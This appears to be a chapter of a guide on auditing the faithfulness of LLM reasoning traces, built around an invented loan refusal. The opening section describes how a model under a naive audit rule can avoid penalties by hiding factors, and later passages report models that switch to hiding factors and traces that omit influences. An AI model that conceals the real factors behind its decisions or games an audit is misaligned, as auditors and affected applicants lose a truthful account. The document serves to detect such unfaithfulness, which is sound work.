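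Testing only the reasons a trace gives would reward traces that leave things out, although it would save runs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse this as a game in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. A model rates the importance of each factor from 0 to 1. The auditor can't check every factor, so they change some and penalise the model for the squared gap between its rating of each changed factor and the measured effect. If the auditor mostly checks highly rated factors, the model can avoid penalties by rating everything zero. Even an accurate rating incurs a penalty when the auditor checks it, because a few reruns measure the effect only roughly.

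Suppose two factors each flip the decision half the time, and the auditor checks one of them with three reruns. An accurate rating of 0.5 has an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or 0.083. Rating both factors zero avoids the check and the penalty. The auditor can correct this by reserving a share α of the checks for factors chosen regardless of their ratings. Two zeros then have an average penalty of α × (0.5² + 0.083), or 0.333α, so accurate ratings have the lower average penalty when α is above a quarter.

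When Zhang and colleagues stated the payoffs explicitly, commercial models switched almost completely between hiding and reporting factors as the audit rule changed. A lender's model doesn't normally receive such payoffs, but a developer who trains or selects models using audit results could create the same pressure. The auditor should therefore always test some factors that the trace doesn't mention and, in a large audit, choose some of them at random from the file.

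### How a result changes a probability

The likelihood ratio shows how much a test result should change the auditor's view:

> likelihood ratio = P(result if the trace is unfaithful) / P(result if it is faithful)
>
> odds after the result = odds before it × likelihood ratio

In this invented example, a third of traces are unfaithful, and a test flags 60% of those and 30% of the faithful ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2, so it raises the odds that a trace is unfaithful from 1:2 to 1:1. A clear result has a ratio of 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so it lowers the odds. The table shows the results for 300 traces and what a second test with the same error rates would add.

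| Result | Unfaithful traces (of 100) | Faithful traces (of 200) | Probability that the trace is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Cleared | 40 | 140 | 22% |
| Cleared twice, independent errors | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Cleared twice, errors correlated at 0.5 | 28 | 119 | 19% |
| Cleared twice, identical errors | 40 | 140 | 22% |
| Flagged once and then cleared, independent errors | 24 | 42 | 36% |

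A second test adds information only if it can tell faithful traces from unfaithful ones among those the first test cleared. If both tests always make the same errors, the second result adds nothing. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, passing the second test lowers the probability that a trace is unfaithful by only 3 percentage points.

Real likelihood ratios can be just as modest. Based on the earlier error rates from the benchmark by Shen and colleagues, for one small model on algebra, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 when the test inserts mistakes and 1.9 when it paraphrases. These figures also depend on human labels that may not match the model's actual reasons.

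The same arithmetic shows how little the auditor can learn from the trace's omission of the religious association. Suppose the auditor starts with a 33% probability that the association affects this application. If the model would mention such an influence only 12.4% of the time, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with religion, the omission lowers that probability to about 30%.

Removing the line is far more informative. The observed 80 and 60 refusals are about 125 times more probable if the true rates are 80% and 60% than if both are 70%. That comparison is biased towards an effect because it uses the rates that best fit the data, but even a likelihood ratio of 12 would raise the probability from 30% to about 84%.

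### Which tests tend to err together

Deleting, truncating or corrupting the trace leaves the 43% debt ratio in the application, so all three edits can fail to reveal the trace's influence for the same reason. Three unchanged answers are therefore not three independent pieces of evidence. The same problem arises if every edit targets a sentence that didn't affect the answer.

A failed planted-mistake test and a passed paraphrase test can have the same cause. A model that ignores its trace will keep its answer after either edit, which counts as a failure in the first test and a pass in the second.

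Scoring one edit in several ways adds even less. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares three measures of how much an edit changed the answer. For every type of edit, each pair of measures had a correlation of at least 0.67.

Some evidence suggests that different tests also fail on the same kinds of trace. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* compares automatic scores with the human labels from Shen and colleagues' benchmark. It reports the probability that a randomly chosen unfaithful trace looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On correct answers, the three most informative scores reached 0.63 to 0.67. On wrong answers, none was detectably better than guessing. A judge model scored 0.83 on correct answers and 0.68 on wrong ones. Agreement between the automatic scores is therefore weak evidence when the answer is wrong, although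 these results don't prove that the scores misjudge the same individual traces.

The score based on deleting steps ran in the wrong direction, at 0.35. Answers changed less when people had labelled the trace faithful, perhaps because a model that has really solved a problem can work out the missing step again. An unchanged answer after a deletion is therefore poor evidence of unfaithfulness.

Tests are more likely to be independent if they fail for different reasons. Changing a fact in the application can mislead if the edit alters something else or leaves a related clue in the file. Neither problem affects a deletion from the trace, so an application edit and a trace deletion make a better pair than two trace edits. But comparisons that share a baseline are still linked. The debt and association results both use the same 80 refusals as their baseline, so if the true refusal rate were 75%,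 both effects would look 5 points too large.

A hint test and a filler test are another useful pair, because the first checks what the trace discloses and the second checks whether the answer depends on the trace. The two often disagreed in Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, as did the hint and unlearning tests. But the researchers could apply the unlearning test only when the model gave the same answer without a trace. Those are largely the cases that fail the filler test, so auditors can rarely use unlearning to double-check a trace that passed it.

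Tests inside the network avoid unnatural edits but have other weaknesses. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a test that finds internal features active both when a model answers directly and when it writes a trace. The test then switches those features off and measures how much the answer's probability falls. In Llama-3.1-8B, scores from neighbouring layers differed by up to 0.3, so an auditor needs to choose the layer before seeing the results.

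Young recommends classifying disclosure with at least two methods. Agreement between them would show that the result doesn't depend on one judge's standard. But two judge models that read the same trace are not independent, and neither can detect an influence that the trace never mentions.

### Reading the loan results together

Suppose the auditor of the invented refusal also runs the empty-trace test and gets 70 refusals in 100. The logged trace, which contains no stated verdict, gave 97. The main results are now:

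| Version | Refusals in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged application, new traces | 80 |
| Debt ratio lowered to 35%, new traces | 30 |
| Association removed, new traces | 60 |
| Unchanged application, logged trace | 97 |
| Unchanged application, logged trace without the debt sentence | 95 |
| Unchanged application, empty trace | 70 |

The two debt results don't conflict, because one test changed the debt itself and the other changed only the trace's sentence about it. Counting the tests for and against would therefore be misleading. The trace as a whole raised refusals by 27 percentage points (95% range 17 to 37), so its text influenced the answer, but that effect barely depended on the debt sentence.

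The two results would be in real conflict if lowering the debt ratio in the application left refusals at 80 but regenerating the trace without any mention of debt cut them sharply, because both concern the influence of debt. The auditor should then check that the edit changed every mention of the ratio, read the new traces to see which figure they use, and repeat both tests with new runs. If the conflict remains, the finding should report both results without averaging them.

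The association result stands whatever the other tests show about debt, because a good result for one influence doesn't make up for the omission of another. The auditor next tests the chess-club version of the application described earlier.

### A model finding

If the auditor had to report before running the chess-club version, the finding could read:

The auditor ran each version of this application 100 times, using the model and settings in the lender's log. The model refused the original 80 times. It refused 30 times when the debt ratio was lowered from 43% to 35%, and 60 times when the line about the religious association was removed. Both the ratio and the line therefore affect how often the model refuses this application. The logged trace mentions the ratio but not the association, so the lender should not present it as a complete explanation. The tests cannot show whether the line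 about the association caused the logged refusal; the estimated probability that it did is between 11% and 63%. They also do not show whether religion or the treasurer's role explains the effect, or whether the model treats other applicants this way.

The tests support claims about this application, and the finding makes none about how the model treats applicants in general. For the logged refusal, it gives only a range. An appendix should give the counts for every test, including the trace edits and controls, and list any planned tests that the auditor didn't run. Here, those include separate tests of the short employment and the small savings.

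A bad finding based on the same results might contain these sentences:

| Bad finding | Error |
|---|---|
| "The model refused the loan because of the applicant's religion." | Treats a change in the refusal rate as the cause of one refusal, and assumes that religion, not the treasurer's role, explains the change |
| "Its concern about debt was a pretext, since deleting that sentence made no difference." | Confuses the sentence with the debt itself, which had the largest measured effect |
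| "Corrupting the sentence about employment also changed little, which confirms that the trace is unfaithful." | Counts two edits to the same trace as independent evidence, and doesn't say what "unfaithful" means |
| "The model discloses 75% of influences, so there is a 25% chance that it hid this one." | Applies an upper bound for a planted manager's note to a different influence and a single trace |
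| "The lender's model discriminates against religious applicants." | Generalises from one application to all applicants |

### How proposed protocols compare

Several researchers have proposed ready-made audit procedures. In one, *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026), a second model rewrites the first step of a trace to contradict the original. The audited model continues from there, and a judge model scores the similarity S between the old and new answers from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is 1 − S. If the answers are too similar after a strong contradiction, the protocol records a violation.

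For an agent based on GPT-4o, the violation rate was 96% on science questions, 92% on general knowledge and 20% on maths. Khanzadeh concludes that many of the traces were "reasoning theater". But the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and corrected it. As in RFEval, returning to the original answer counts against a model even if it explains the correction openly. The protocol also lacks a harmless rewording as a control.

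The sample size is unclear. The paper describes a set of 500 queries but reports an overall rate of 76.7% from 30 traces. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from those 30, because rates that round to 96%, 92% and 20% require at least 23, 12 and 5 traces, or 40 in total. For the invented loan, the protocol could count a silent correction of the debt ratio as a violation, and it wouldn't test the association.

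Saffarini's corruption protocol also tests whether a model can detect the planted error. Saffarini warns that a fixed template with numbered steps can raise the apparent detection rate from below 5% to above 95%, because the model only has to match text.

Pres and colleagues describe a check closer to what the loan auditor needs. It changes the factors given as decisive in the trace, then compares the model's behaviour on the original and changed inputs with what the trace implies. The invented trace would probably pass, because refusals fall sharply when the debt is lowered. To catch the omitted association, the auditor would also need the checks on unmentioned factors that Zhang and colleagues recommend.

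### What rules and standards require

Neither the two relevant articles of the EU AI Act nor the standards ISO/IEC 42001 and ISA 500 require tests of this kind.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, the Act's record-keeping article requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article doesn't mention prompts, reasoning traces or sampling settings, and its list of minimum log contents applies only to remote biometric identification. A log could therefore meet the wording of Article 12 but lack the information an auditor needs to recreate a loan decision.

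These duties take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including credit assessment, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the rules.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision (European Commission, *Article 86*). The article doesn't require the organisation that made the decision to test whether the explanation is faithful. The consumer group BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these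 explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the lender sent the invented trace, the applicant might dispute the debt figures but would have no reason to ask about the association.

It is unclear whether applicants can already use this right. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III among the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to be in force, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections contain the rules that classify systems as high-risk.

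ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, including policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. It doesn't prescribe tests of reasoning traces. An organisation could include such tests in its own controls, but certification alone wouldn't show that it had run them.

ISA 500 governs evidence in audits of financial statements, so it applies to the loan case only by analogy. It treats consistent evidence from different sources, or of different kinds, as more persuasive than the same items considered separately. When sources conflict, the auditor must decide what further work would resolve the matter. By that standard, a model's reasoning trace and its later account of its reasons would only weakly corroborate each other, while reruns with changed facts would provide a different kind of evidence.
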